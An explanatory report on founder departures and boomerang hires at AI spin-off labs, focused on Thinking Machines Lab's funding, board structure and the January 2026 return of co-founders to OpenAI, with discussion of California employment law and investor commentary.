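# Founder departures and boomerang hires at AI spin-off laboratories: Thinking Machines Lab and comparable cases

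## Thinking Machines Lab and the companies founded by former OpenAI, Google and Meta staff

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched it in February 2025 with five co-founders, and by July it had raised about $2 billion. In January 2026, two of those co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the team (Fortune, 2026). A former employee whom a company rehires is called a boomerang hire.

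Several commentators took the returns as a sign of a general weakness in AI spin-offs, arguing that these companies can raise enormous sums and still not keep their founders. "Spin-off" here means a new company started by people who left an established one, not a division separated from its parent, and OpenAI did not set up Thinking Machines. Whether the commentators were right depends a good deal on what the investors had paid for.

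Before Thinking Machines, former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2026 it was an established developer with large computing capacity and revenue. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, from late 2025, described a later wave of founders. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. William Fedus, another former OpenAI researcher, leads Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was leaving to start a company. Jeff Dean came from Google, and his new company, Discovery Loop, planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese edition of a report by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital.

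### Why investors fund a company without a product

Investors call the younger companies neolabs. These are heavily funded AI companies that well-known researchers founded to do frontier research, often before having anything to sell. In *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, Likomanova compares them to privately funded research institutions that look like start-ups. Likomanova is head of talent at Radical Ventures, which invests in such companies, so the description is favorable.

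There is no agreed definition of a "neolab". Leonis Capital counted 119 that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, most of them without revenue. Radical Ventures counted a little over 40, which had raised $40 billion over three years. The venture firm NEA put the combined private valuation of all AI research labs at roughly $1.68 trillion, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence made up almost all of it. Thinking Machines, at $12 billion, would be under one per cent of that.

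The Leonis report attributes this money to a change in how quickly research can become a product. In the 2010s venture firms preferred software because a few million dollars could build a product, and usage figures showed within months whether anyone wanted it. Companies built on hard science needed hundreds of millions of dollars and years of waiting. With foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many products, the research can still fail, but a breakthrough can reach paying customers in months. OpenAI and Anthropic had both grown from research groups into large businesses, and Radical Ventures (2026) noted that investors cite such companies as proof that a new team can reach the frontier.

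That explains why investors want to back neolabs, but not the prices they pay. Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also spend investors' money for years before they sell anything. But a biotechnology company goes through clinical trials and a regulator's decision, and each stage gives investors new evidence for setting a price. A neolab has few such stages, so investors go by who founded it, who has agreed to join and who vouches for it, and sometimes by how eagerly other investors are bidding. Leonis likens the process to an auction of people who have left large companies. If that is right, a founder's departure from a neolab differs from one at a software company with customers, because it removes part of what the investors bought.

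After ChatGPT, OpenAI turned from a research organisation into a company with products to ship, and some of its researchers disliked the change. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, explains Murati's success in recruiting by quoting a former employee: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." According to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2026) reposted in January, many leading researchers also believed that models like ChatGPT and Claude had reached a dead end, and suspected that the chance to raise large sums quickly would not last. Events in 2026 have weakened the case for the first belief, but it still helps to explain why people left very good jobs.

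Investors also thought an acquihire, the purchase of a company mainly for its staff, would limit their losses. In an interview about Thinking Machines for *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures imagined Microsoft paying one or two billion dollars for Murati's team. Investors would then recover their money through their liquidation preference, the right to collect before ordinary shareholders in a sale. Butler called the investment an option on "the next Meta, the next Google". Likomanova reports that investors treat elite researchers as an asset class, on the theory that a good team keeps its value even if the business fails.

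But the floor holds only if a buyer hires the whole team and pays the company for it. When an incumbent hires the researchers one by one, it pays them instead of the company, and the investors are left with whatever cash and technology remain.

### Six co-founders, all from OpenAI

Murati came to AI from product management. *Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame* (Smith, 2025) traces her career through Tesla, where she worked on the Model X, and Leap Motion, an augmented-reality start-up, to OpenAI, which she joined in June 2018. She became chief technology officer there in 2022 and served as interim chief executive for three days in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman. In September 2024 she announced that she was leaving OpenAI, and within a month she was discussing an investment of more than $100 million. She had a recruiting plan at that stage,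 but people close to her told reporters that there was no clear product plan, according to Contrary Research.

Thinking Machines Lab announced itself on 18 February 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. On its page *Thinking Machines*, the seed investor Lightspeed names six co-founders, not including Schoenholz: Murati as chief executive, John Schulman as chief scientist, Zoph as chief technology officer, and Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Metz without further titles.

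All six had worked at OpenAI, though for some it was not their longest or most recent job. Schulman co-founded OpenAI, then spent five months at Anthropic before joining Murati (Goldman, 2025, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*). Weng worked at OpenAI from February 2018 to November 2024 and rose to vice president for safety research (The Org, *Lilian Weng*). Metz had been a research scientist there.

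Zoph's longest stay had been at Google, where he spent six years, according to Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI*. His Stanford HAI biography says he worked at Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups, on neural architecture search, which uses software to design neural networks, and later on large language models. At OpenAI he became vice president for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He left on the same day as Murati, according to Reuters' *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati’s AI startup comes to light*.

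Tulloch's career was even less centred on OpenAI. The Org's *Andrew Tulloch* dates his time at Meta from April 2012 to September 2023, more than eleven years, most recently as a distinguished engineer on machine learning systems. He spent thirteen months at OpenAI, where he worked on training GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Founders who "go back" could therefore be returning to a former employer other than OpenAI.

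Accounts differ on how many of the first staff came from OpenAI. Reuters' *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati launches AI startup* (2025) reported a team of about 30, roughly two-thirds of them (some 20 people) from OpenAI. Goldman wrote that at least seven of the 29 employees came from there. That number matches the seven people named in Goldman's article and leaves out Tulloch, who had been at OpenAI until the previous November. The Reuters figure is better, and Contrary Research also gives 20. The others came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Character.AI. The company's value lay in its people, and about two-thirds of the early team had come from OpenAI, which knew their work and had good reason to want them back.

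### Murati's control of the board

The six co-founders did not have equal legal power. In spring 2025 The Information, a technology news site, obtained documents that the company had shared with prospective investors. They gave Murati as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. With four other directors, for example, she would have five votes to their four and could win any board vote. The site also reported, in Garfinkle's summary, that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. Those shares would protect the founders as a group against investors in shareholder votes, while the board provision would protect only Murati, including against her co-founders.

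According to a later article by The Information, this control covered whether to accept an offer for the company, whether to dismiss an executive, and how much executives earn. Lawyers told the site it was unprecedented. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures had seen one similar arrangement in 25 years of investing, in the same month. He thought it addressed a real problem, since investors gain board seats with each funding round until they can outvote the founders. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it "invalidates the core function of the board", because the other directors no longer decide anything important.

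Both were thinking about conflicts between founders and investors, but the terms also affect relations among founders. A co-founder who disagreed with Murati about selling the company, or about who should run its research, could try to persuade her but could not expect to win a vote. The alternative was to leave, which was easy for people with these careers.

### What the company was worth

Thinking Machines Lab closed its seed round, the first substantial investment in a new company, in July 2025. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia, AMD, Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco and Jane Street took part. In *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, Hinchliffe (2025) called it the largest seed round ever.

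Reports disagree about the valuation, mostly because some give the pre-money value and others the post-money value. Pre-money value is what the parties agree a company is worth before the new investment, and post-money value is that figure plus the new cash. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported in June that the company had raised close to $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, which makes the post-money valuation about $12 billion. Most reports, including Gülen's *Mira Murati’s AI startup lands massive $2B seed* (2025), gave the $12 billion figure when the company confirmed the round in July. Other reports had repeated the $10 billion without saying it was pre-money. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) then treated the $12 billion as a jump in price since the spring,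 when it may have been the same price with the cash added.

Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* is the outlier, with a valuation of $8 billion pre-money, which implies about $10 billion post-money. Somebody probably took the $10 billion to include the new cash and subtracted $2 billion from it. Bloomberg's wording is explicit and fits the July reports, so the seed round valued Thinking Machines at about $12 billion post-money, and the new investors received roughly a sixth of the company for their $2 billion.

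For the founders most of this was wealth on paper. Founders and employees usually receive shares that vest, which means they gain full ownership only over time. A common schedule in Silicon Valley lasts four years, with the first quarter of the shares vesting after one year. On that schedule, a hypothetical co-founder promised 5 per cent of a $12 billion company would have a stake worth $600 million on paper, but would keep only $150 million of it if they left after a year. That is a strong reason to stay, unless another employer offers to compensate them for the shares they would lose.

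Even vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Founders and staff can do so through a secondary sale, in which they sell their own shares to investors before the company goes public or is acquired. Axios reports that AI founders have had growing access to such sales, and gives this as one reason they leave more readily than earlier founders did.

### Tinker

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched its first product, Tinker, a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further so that it does a particular job better. Tinker works on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning a large model normally requires many processors working in sync, and a hardware fault can ruin a long run. With Tinker, a researcher can write the training procedure in Python on a laptop, and the company's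 clusters run it. Switching from a small model to a large one requires changing a single line of code.

The company kept costs down with a known technique called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Because the additions are small, many customers can share the same machines. Tinker's first users included research groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Stanford group raised a Llama model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15 to 50 per cent, according to Contrary Research. Tinker was free at first and had a waiting list. Thinking Machines later opened it to everyone and charged by the amount of text processed, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*.

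Tinker was a useful tool, and researchers liked it. But it was modest compared with the company's stated aim of building frontier models, since it improved other companies' models. As of January 2026, it was the only product the company sold. The Decoder reported that a consumer voice assistant and the company's own models were due later that year.

By November 2025, Thinking Machines was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion. The Decoder called this more than five times the previous round, which fits the lower figure for the seed valuation. Compared with $12 billion, it is a little over four times. Tinker alone could hardly explain the increase, so the new investors, like those in July, would mostly have been paying for the team and for models it had yet to release.

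## The return of Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz to OpenAI in January 2026

By the second week of January 2026, Thinking Machines had been trying to raise money for about two months without closing a round. Alex Heath's AI industry newsletter, Sources, reported in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people* (2026) that the company was struggling to do so. Tulloch, a co-founder, had left for Meta in October 2025. On 14 January, two more co-founders, Zoph and Metz, left for OpenAI along with Schoenholz.

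### Monday 12 to Thursday 15 January

On the Monday, Zoph told Murati that he was "considering leaving", according to a memo that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, sent to staff on the Wednesday and that Heath saw. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as summarised by The Independent (2026), described a larger and less friendly meeting. Zoph and two other people argued that he should have more power to make decisions, and Murati responded by asking about his own recent work. The Independent puts this meeting two days before the dismissal, so it also fell on the Monday. It may be the conversation Simo described, or there may have been two.

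At an all-staff meeting on Wednesday, Murati announced that she had fired Zoph, a person familiar with the matter told The Information. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz separately posted on the company's Slack that they were quitting. This caught Murati off guard, according to The Decoder.

Kylie Robison of Core Memory, a technology publication, first reported the dismissal the same day. Murati then confirmed on X that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and, in the same post, named Soumith Chintala as the new chief technology officer. About an hour later, Simo announced on X that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were joining OpenAI. "This has been in the works for several weeks," she wrote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reports both posts and is timestamped 1:32 a.m. UTC on 15 January, which is 5:32 p.m. on Wednesday 14 January in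 San Francisco. Murati's staff meeting, the resignations and OpenAI's announcement therefore probably all fell within one working day.

OpenAI had also decided that Zoph would report to Simo, and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). This fits Simo's statement that the talks had gone on for weeks, since OpenAI is unlikely to have hired three people and arranged them into a team in the hour after Murati's post.

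Kahn and Goldman name two more researchers who left on Thursday: Lia Guy, who was going to OpenAI, and Ian O'Connell, whose destination they do not give. Heath reported that other employees were in talks with OpenAI but that nobody yet knew how many would go. The Decoder counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI, which matches the five names. Murati had herself left OpenAI while it was raising money, and had recruited from it in much the same way.

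### Two accounts of the dismissal

Unnamed people told The Information, Core Memory and WIRED that Murati had told staff she fired Zoph for reasons including poor performance, "unethical conduct" and speaking with competitors, and that he had allegedly shared confidential information with rivals. Zoph told the Wall Street Journal that Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited his performance or unethical conduct as a reason, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". Simo told OpenAI staff that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

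Murati's and Simo's posts are public, and Zoph made his statement on the record. Heath saw Simo's memo, and both Bloomberg and WIRED reported its contents, so there is little doubt about what it said. But Simo was writing to her own staff about people she had just hired, and she had an obvious interest in presenting the hires well. Nobody has suggested that she was there when Zoph and Murati spoke on Monday, so her version of what happened presumably came from Zoph.

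Thinking Machines' account is harder to check because, apart from the words "parted ways", its reasons reached the public only through unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague’s Startup*, which relays WIRED's report, attributes the claim about confidential information to sources close to Thinking Machines, who also had an interest in the dispute. The company did not comment on the record to Gizmodo or Fortune. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since employers seldom explain a dismissal in public and can face a defamation claim if they do.

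Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information treated these as competing narratives and called the details "murky". But Zoph's statement about what the company told him and the leaks about what Murati told everyone else can both be accurate. It is also undisputed that Zoph was talking to a competitor, since Simo said the hires had been in the works for weeks. The serious disagreement is over whether he did anything improper, and the public record doesn't settle it.

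The two sides also disagree about why Murati fired Zoph, her chief technology officer. In Simo's and Zoph's version, she fired him after learning that he might leave. In Thinking Machines' version, she fired him over his conduct and work. She could have had both reasons. Zoph knew the company's research plans, and if she learned on Monday that he might join OpenAI, she had grounds to end his access quickly whatever she thought of him, as many companies do when a senior person is about to join a competitor. On that reading, the dismissal changed when and how Zoph left, but he was probably going anyway.

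Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz can fairly be counted as people OpenAI won back, although Zoph's last two days at Thinking Machines remain in dispute. OpenAI had been recruiting him for weeks, and Metz and Schoenholz resigned by choice. The case is therefore relevant to whether neolabs can keep their people, as it would hardly be if Murati had dismissed a co-founder who wanted to stay.

### What the founders disagreed about

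The reported quarrel was about what the company should build and who should decide. Heath's sources said that Thinking Machines lacked a clear product or business strategy. Heath also wrote that it had not been training its own foundation model, in a year when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all made large gains. If Heath was right, the company's plan to release its own models in 2026 was still some way from completion. A former OpenAI researcher who kept in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman of "frustrations about the lack of clarity" over product direction, but said these issues had been resolved more recently, which makes them a weaker explanation for the January resignations.

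According to the Journal, Zoph asked for more authority at the Monday meeting. Although he was chief technology officer, the Journal's sources said that he had taken a technical role with fewer responsibilities in July 2025. Zoph said that he had spent two months as an individual contributor, doing technical work without managing others. He said that managers commonly return to such work and that he had taken part in several projects. By January he wanted more authority, but Murati's voting power on the board meant that he could get it only if she agreed.

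Her voting power could not stop people from leaving. Heath compared the week with November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman but had to reverse itself within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to resign unless he came back. The comparison is loose, as Heath acknowledged, because the stakes were lower at Thinking Machines and most of its staff stayed.

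The other proposed explanation is pay. The former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to get people back. None of the reports gives a figure for Zoph, Metz or Schoenholz, so outsiders cannot compare the offers with what the three gave up. The claim is plausible because they held shares in a company that might never be worth $50 billion, while OpenAI could offer cash and shares in a company already discussing a stock market listing. But the claim's only source did not work at Thinking Machines and heard about the offers second-hand.

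The new reporting lines slightly support the idea that the three wanted to work on products. They joined Simo's side of the company, which built and sold the products, rather than reporting to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Kahn and Goldman suggest that the three may have wanted more applied work than Thinking Machines gave them. The placement also suited Zoph's old speciality, as he had run post-training at OpenAI. He moved to Google after five months.

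### Chintala's appointment and the talks with investors

Murati replaced Zoph with Chintala the same day. Chintala was one of the creators of PyTorch, the free software library that most AI researchers use to build and train neural networks, and had joined Thinking Machines only in November. Murati called him "a brilliant and seasoned leader" (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI rehires top talent as Murati’s $12B startup loses co-founders*). His background in tools for building models made him a sensible choice for a company whose only product was a service for training other people's models. But Zoph had worked on the models themselves, and the appointment did not replace his experience of post-training at OpenAI, which was presumably part of what investors had wanted.

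Of the six co-founders, Murati, Schulman and Weng remained. The company had lost half its founders within eleven months of its launch.

The departures came at a bad time for the company's fundraising. Several investors told Palazzolo on the Wednesday night that the announcement had caught them completely off guard, so Murati had apparently not warned them after Monday's meeting. The Decoder, relaying The Information's later report, wrote that some investors were "rattled" and that the $50 billion round could be in jeopardy. The Information was more cautious in one headline, writing that the departures "could complicate" fundraising.

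Heath's report suggests that the round was in trouble before OpenAI's hires. If Thinking Machines had already been struggling for a couple of months, investors had doubts about the price while Zoph and Metz still worked there. The trouble with the round may even have contributed to the departures, because someone whose shares would be worth four times as much after a successful round has less reason to stay if the round looks unlikely. No one has reported that Zoph, Metz or Schoenholz reasoned like this. After the departures, investors who had hesitated at $50 billion were considering a company with three co-founders instead of five.

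The former OpenAI researcher also suggested that Simo had seen an opportunity to disrupt the fundraising by hiring prominent staff, but this is speculation from someone outside both companies. OpenAI already had enough reason to want Zoph back, since it knew his work and was losing ground to Google and Anthropic. Damage to a competitor would have been a welcome side effect. Gizmodo also notes that Murati reportedly supplied material that the OpenAI board used against Altman in 2023, but nothing in the reports connects this to the hires.

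### What a former employer can do in court

A non-compete clause in Zoph's contract with Thinking Machines could not have stopped him from working for OpenAI, at least in California. Such clauses forbid employees to join a competitor for some period after leaving. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception even for narrow restrictions. Two more laws took effect in 2024. One made it unlawful to include a void non-compete clause in an employment contract, and the other extended the ban to contracts signed in other states.

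There is an exception for a person who sells a business, or all their shares in one, who can agree not to compete with the buyer. An incumbent that acquires a whole company can therefore bind its founders for a time, but one that hires the researchers individually gives up that protection. This matters to anyone investing in a neolab, because neither the neolab nor its investors can bind a founder who resigns in this way. If Microsoft had paid a billion dollars or more for Murati's team, as Don Butler imagined, it would also have bought the right to keep the team from leaving for a competitor.

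The former employer is left mostly with trade-secret law and any confidentiality agreement the employee signed. California has its own trade-secret statute, and Congress passed a federal one, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, in 2016. Under both, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The company must show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly. In a claim under California's statute, it must also identify the secret "with reasonable particularity" before it can demand evidence about it from the other side, so a general complaint that a researcher knows too much is not enough.

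This standard is difficult for AI research. Suppose a researcher spends three months learning that a certain mixture of training data makes a model worse at mathematics, then leaves that mixture out of the plan at the next job. The new employer has saved three months and some expensive computing time, but nobody has copied a file or sent an email, and the researcher's new colleagues may not know why the plan omits the mixture. The old employer and the researcher would disagree about whether the result was a trade secret or part of the researcher's experience. A court could in principle side with the old employer, but the employer would first have to discover that the researcher had used the result.

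Some American states recognize a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a court keep someone out of a job they could hardly do without using their former employer's secrets. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would create a non-compete clause after the fact. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge likewise cannot block a person from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court also refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement so broad that it would have kept a securities trader out of his field.

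Officers also owe their company loyalty while they work there. This duty can bar them from recruiting colleagues for a competitor, but it does not bar them from looking for another job. Everyone agrees that Zoph was in talks with OpenAI before he left, but that alone would not have given Thinking Machines much of a case. The allegation about confidential information would have been a stronger basis for a claim, if the company had evidence for it.

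Newcomer's *AI talent wars a wildcard for founders*, written in response to the January departures, raised the problem of valuable knowledge that exists mainly in researchers' heads. It said there had not yet been a major lawsuit accusing a leading AI researcher of stealing secrets, but thought one was "probably only a matter of time". Its model for such a lawsuit was the dispute over Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 and started a company that Uber bought within months. Waymo, the Google project's successor, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded some 14,000 files before leaving. Uber settled during the trial for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. The downloads made that case strong, and a researcher who leaves with only what they remember creates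 no such record.

By the time Newcomer wrote, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already sued OpenAI. Its September 2025 complaint alleged that OpenAI hired xAI employees to obtain its trade secrets, although none of those employees was as prominent as Levandowski or Zoph. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because it described what former xAI employees had allegedly done but contained too little about OpenAI's own conduct. A company that loses researchers has to connect the new employer to whatever they took, in addition to showing that they took it.

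Reports from the week of the January departures mention no lawsuit by Thinking Machines against Zoph or OpenAI, but they are too early to show whether it sued later. The company had reasons to hesitate. Andreessen Horowitz, which had led its seed round, was also a major backer of OpenAI, as Newcomer pointed out, so a lawsuit would have set two of the firm's investments against each other. A public fight over what Zoph knew would also have kept his departure in the news while Murati was asking investors for money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a similar difficulty across the industry, where AI companies compete for staff while investing in one another, buying one another's services and relying on the same cloud providers.

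Apple, which is far larger and had no funding round to protect, did sue OpenAI in 2026. That suit is not evidence of what happened at Thinking Machines, and filing a complaint does not prove the allegations in it. In practice, a young company in California still keeps researchers through pay, vesting shares, and work they would rather do there than anywhere else.

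## What Newcomer, Verdict and other commentators concluded

Most of the commentary on the January departures appeared within three days of them. Heath wrote on 15 January, and Fortune and the venture capital newsletter Newcomer followed on the 16th. M.G. Siegler, a former venture investor, was still updating a blog post on the 17th. The business technology site Verdict drew the broadest conclusion, in an undated commentary. The coverage was hasty in places, and Kahn and Goldman, for example, call Zoph "Brett". None of the writers counted how many founders leave AI companies and how many stay.

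### Founder exits as a risk for investors

Newcomer's Renbarger and Weber (2026) wrote in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* that investors used to worry little about a founder quitting for a $100 million job offer, but that this had changed. They had heard that the bidding for staff had spread to companies that build applications on other developers' models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had reportedly won over one intern with a $20 million package. They added that even the best-funded start-ups now had to find money to keep staff as well as buy computing power.

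Neolabs may not have much money left for pay after covering computing. In Latent Space's *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz said that computing typically takes 80 per cent of what such companies raise. If that held for Thinking Machines, its $2 billion seed round left about $400 million for everything else. The heads of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire AI experts, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in Low (2026), *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*. Packages that large usually pay out over several years and mostly in shares, so the comparison is rough, but a neolab still could not match many of them.

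The Journal also found that investors were questioning founders more closely about their motives. Dave Munichiello of GV, Google's venture capital arm, wanted to know whether they were "in it for 10 years" or had "four houses that they need to pay" for. One company that GV backs, Flapping Airplanes, avoids the bidding by recruiting people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a trading firm. It raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion with 11 employees. So investors will sometimes fund a team without famous researchers on staff, though this one had Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as an adviser and Jeff Dean as an investor.

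Martin Casado, Wang's colleague, was less worried about founder exits. He told Latent Space that the same competition for talent had produced a historic number of acquihires, some of them very good for investors, and that the overall effect was "probably net positive". Character.AI, one of the firm's portfolio companies, made a licensing deal with Google in August 2024, and its co-founder Noam Shazeer returned to Google as part of it. Google paid Character.AI for the licence, but no report mentions OpenAI paying Thinking Machines anything for Zoph and Metz. Casado's argument is about founders who leave as part of a deal, so it provides little reassurance about founders who simply resign.

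Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI for a second time in June and did not allow xAI to amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She reasoned that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. The ruling gives companies little reason to slow their hiring from competitors.

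### Andreessen Horowitz on both sides of the bidding

Because Andreessen Horowitz had backed both Thinking Machines and OpenAI, Renbarger and Weber concluded that it and similar firms are in effect giving competing companies the money to outbid each other for staff. Some of the money invested in AI research then raises the pay of a few researchers without funding any more research.

Venture firms used to avoid such conflicts. In 2024, Business Insider described the old unwritten rule that a firm could back Uber or Lyft, but not both. By then, Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. According to Not Boring's profile *a16z*, the firm has invested in ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies. The January departures did not deter it from backing OpenAI. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round at a post-money valuation of $852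 billion, and named Andreessen Horowitz among the firms that co-led it.

Other investors were also backing rival labs. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) cited Sequoia and Altimeter, two OpenAI investors that were about to invest in Anthropic. At least a dozen of OpenAI's venture investors had stakes in both companies, according to Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*. Andreessen Horowitz was not one of them at that point.

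When a researcher leaves Thinking Machines for OpenAI, a firm that holds shares in both has some protection that an investor in Thinking Machines alone lacks, because OpenAI may gain part of what Thinking Machines loses. But venture money explains only part of the bidding for researchers. Meta, which hired Tulloch from Thinking Machines and Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence, pays its researchers out of advertising revenue and could have made those offers regardless of what Andreessen Horowitz did.

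### Whether the pay reflects real value or a bubble

Renbarger and Weber gave two possible explanations for the pay. A few people may now account for a much larger share of a company's value than before, or the pay may be a by-product of inflated valuations in a bubble. If a few people do account for most of the value, they wrote, that has big implications for the cap table, the record of who owns how much of a company. Presumably they meant that such people could demand more equity. But they thought that leaving a well-funded start-up for the more mature OpenAI could be a sign of a bubble, and that Zoph and Metz might have taken "the bird in the hand".

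This argument has some merit, but the departures don't help much in choosing between the two explanations. Founders know more about their company than outside investors do, and a founder who believed Thinking Machines was worth $50 billion would be giving up a lot by leaving. But a founder can also think the valuation is fair and still prefer something safer. If a founder's shares have an even chance of being worth $600 million or nothing, they are worth $300 million on average, yet many people would rather have a certain $200 million. And if a few researchers really are worth enormous sums, OpenAI would bid for them with or without a bubble.

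Wang argued that particular people have real value because they can "move needles", and that other companies must agree or they would not pay so much for them. This argument is close to circular, because the high pay is what needs explaining. When Wang explained why her firm had backed Thinking Machines, she named Murati and Schulman, who were both still there. She was speaking a month after the January departures and was unlikely to name people who had just left. But if the firm invested mainly because of those two, it lost less than the number of departed co-founders suggests. Half of the co-founders had gone, and Siegler joked in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab* that investors might want half off the price. In a footnote about Safe Superintelligence, which had also lost a co-founder, Siegler conceded that "maybe Sutskever is all you need".

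### The cycle that Verdict described

Verdict described a repeating pattern in which well-known researchers leave an incumbent, start a company and raise huge sums on their reputations before there is a product. Other researchers join them, and within months "more stable incumbents" hire some of the team away, because start-ups cannot match what a company like Meta pays. Verdict said this appears to have become the norm.

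Verdict drew its evidence from three companies: Thinking Machines, which had lost Tulloch, Zoph and Metz; Safe Superintelligence, which had lost Gross; and H Company, a French start-up that had lost three of its five co-founders. Verdict's timing is about right, at least for the first two. Tulloch left eight months after Thinking Machines launched, Zoph and Metz left after eleven, and Gross left about a year after Safe Superintelligence began.

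Less evidence supports the idea that founders return to their former employers. Of these seven people, only Tulloch, Zoph and Metz, all from Thinking Machines, are known to have done so. Gross had been an executive at Apple, so Meta was a new employer. Verdict does not say where the H Company founders went. It attributes their departures to investors having too much control over the company's direction. Murati's control of the board was meant to prevent that problem, which is different from an incumbent offering more money.

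Verdict also mentions Aravind Srinivas, who founded the AI search company Perplexity after working at OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Both left incumbents, but Verdict names no co-founder who then left either of their companies. The two cases therefore do not show the full cycle, and more research might have shown them to be counterexamples.

It also describes Meta as "acqui-hiring" key people from Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. The term obscures who received Meta's offers, which matters to investors. Meta had reportedly tried and failed to buy both companies before it recruited individuals, so its offers went to those individuals and not to the shareholders.

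Incumbents were losing researchers too. Renbarger and Weber pointed out that OpenAI had lost many to Meta, Anthropic and others in the year before it won back Zoph and Metz. In August 2026, after a fourth co-founder left Thinking Machines, Axios wrote that even well-funded start-ups can struggle to keep founders, but it described the same trouble at much larger companies. Several of Meta's most expensive recruits had left soon after joining. Google had just lost John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. It had also just lost Shazeer to OpenAI, after he had already left once to start a company and then returned. If people across the field change jobs often, founders may be leaving spin-offs for reasons that have little to do with the companies being spin-offs.

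### Pay, computing power and products

Kahn and Goldman went further than the others in explaining why people leave. They proposed three causes, the first of which was pay. Neolabs can promise their founders shares that may be worth billions, but they cannot give many employees the large cash packages that incumbents offer. Their shares are also riskier than those of larger companies. Google and Meta had offered researchers stock that vested quickly and that they could sometimes sell within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked about going public within a year or two.

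The next possible reason for founders to leave was computing power. Incumbents buy so many chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, gives them priority, and Google also makes its own, so a neolab may struggle to get enough. But Kahn and Goldman noted that a company without customers can use nearly all its chips for research. A hypothetical neolab with 10,000 chips and 50 researchers has 200 chips for each. An incumbent with 300,000 chips that uses two-thirds of them to serve customers and shares the rest among 1,000 researchers has only 100 for each. The neolab is therefore better for a founder who wants to run many small experiments, but one who wants to train a frontier model may need tens of thousands of chips at once, which only the incumbent has.

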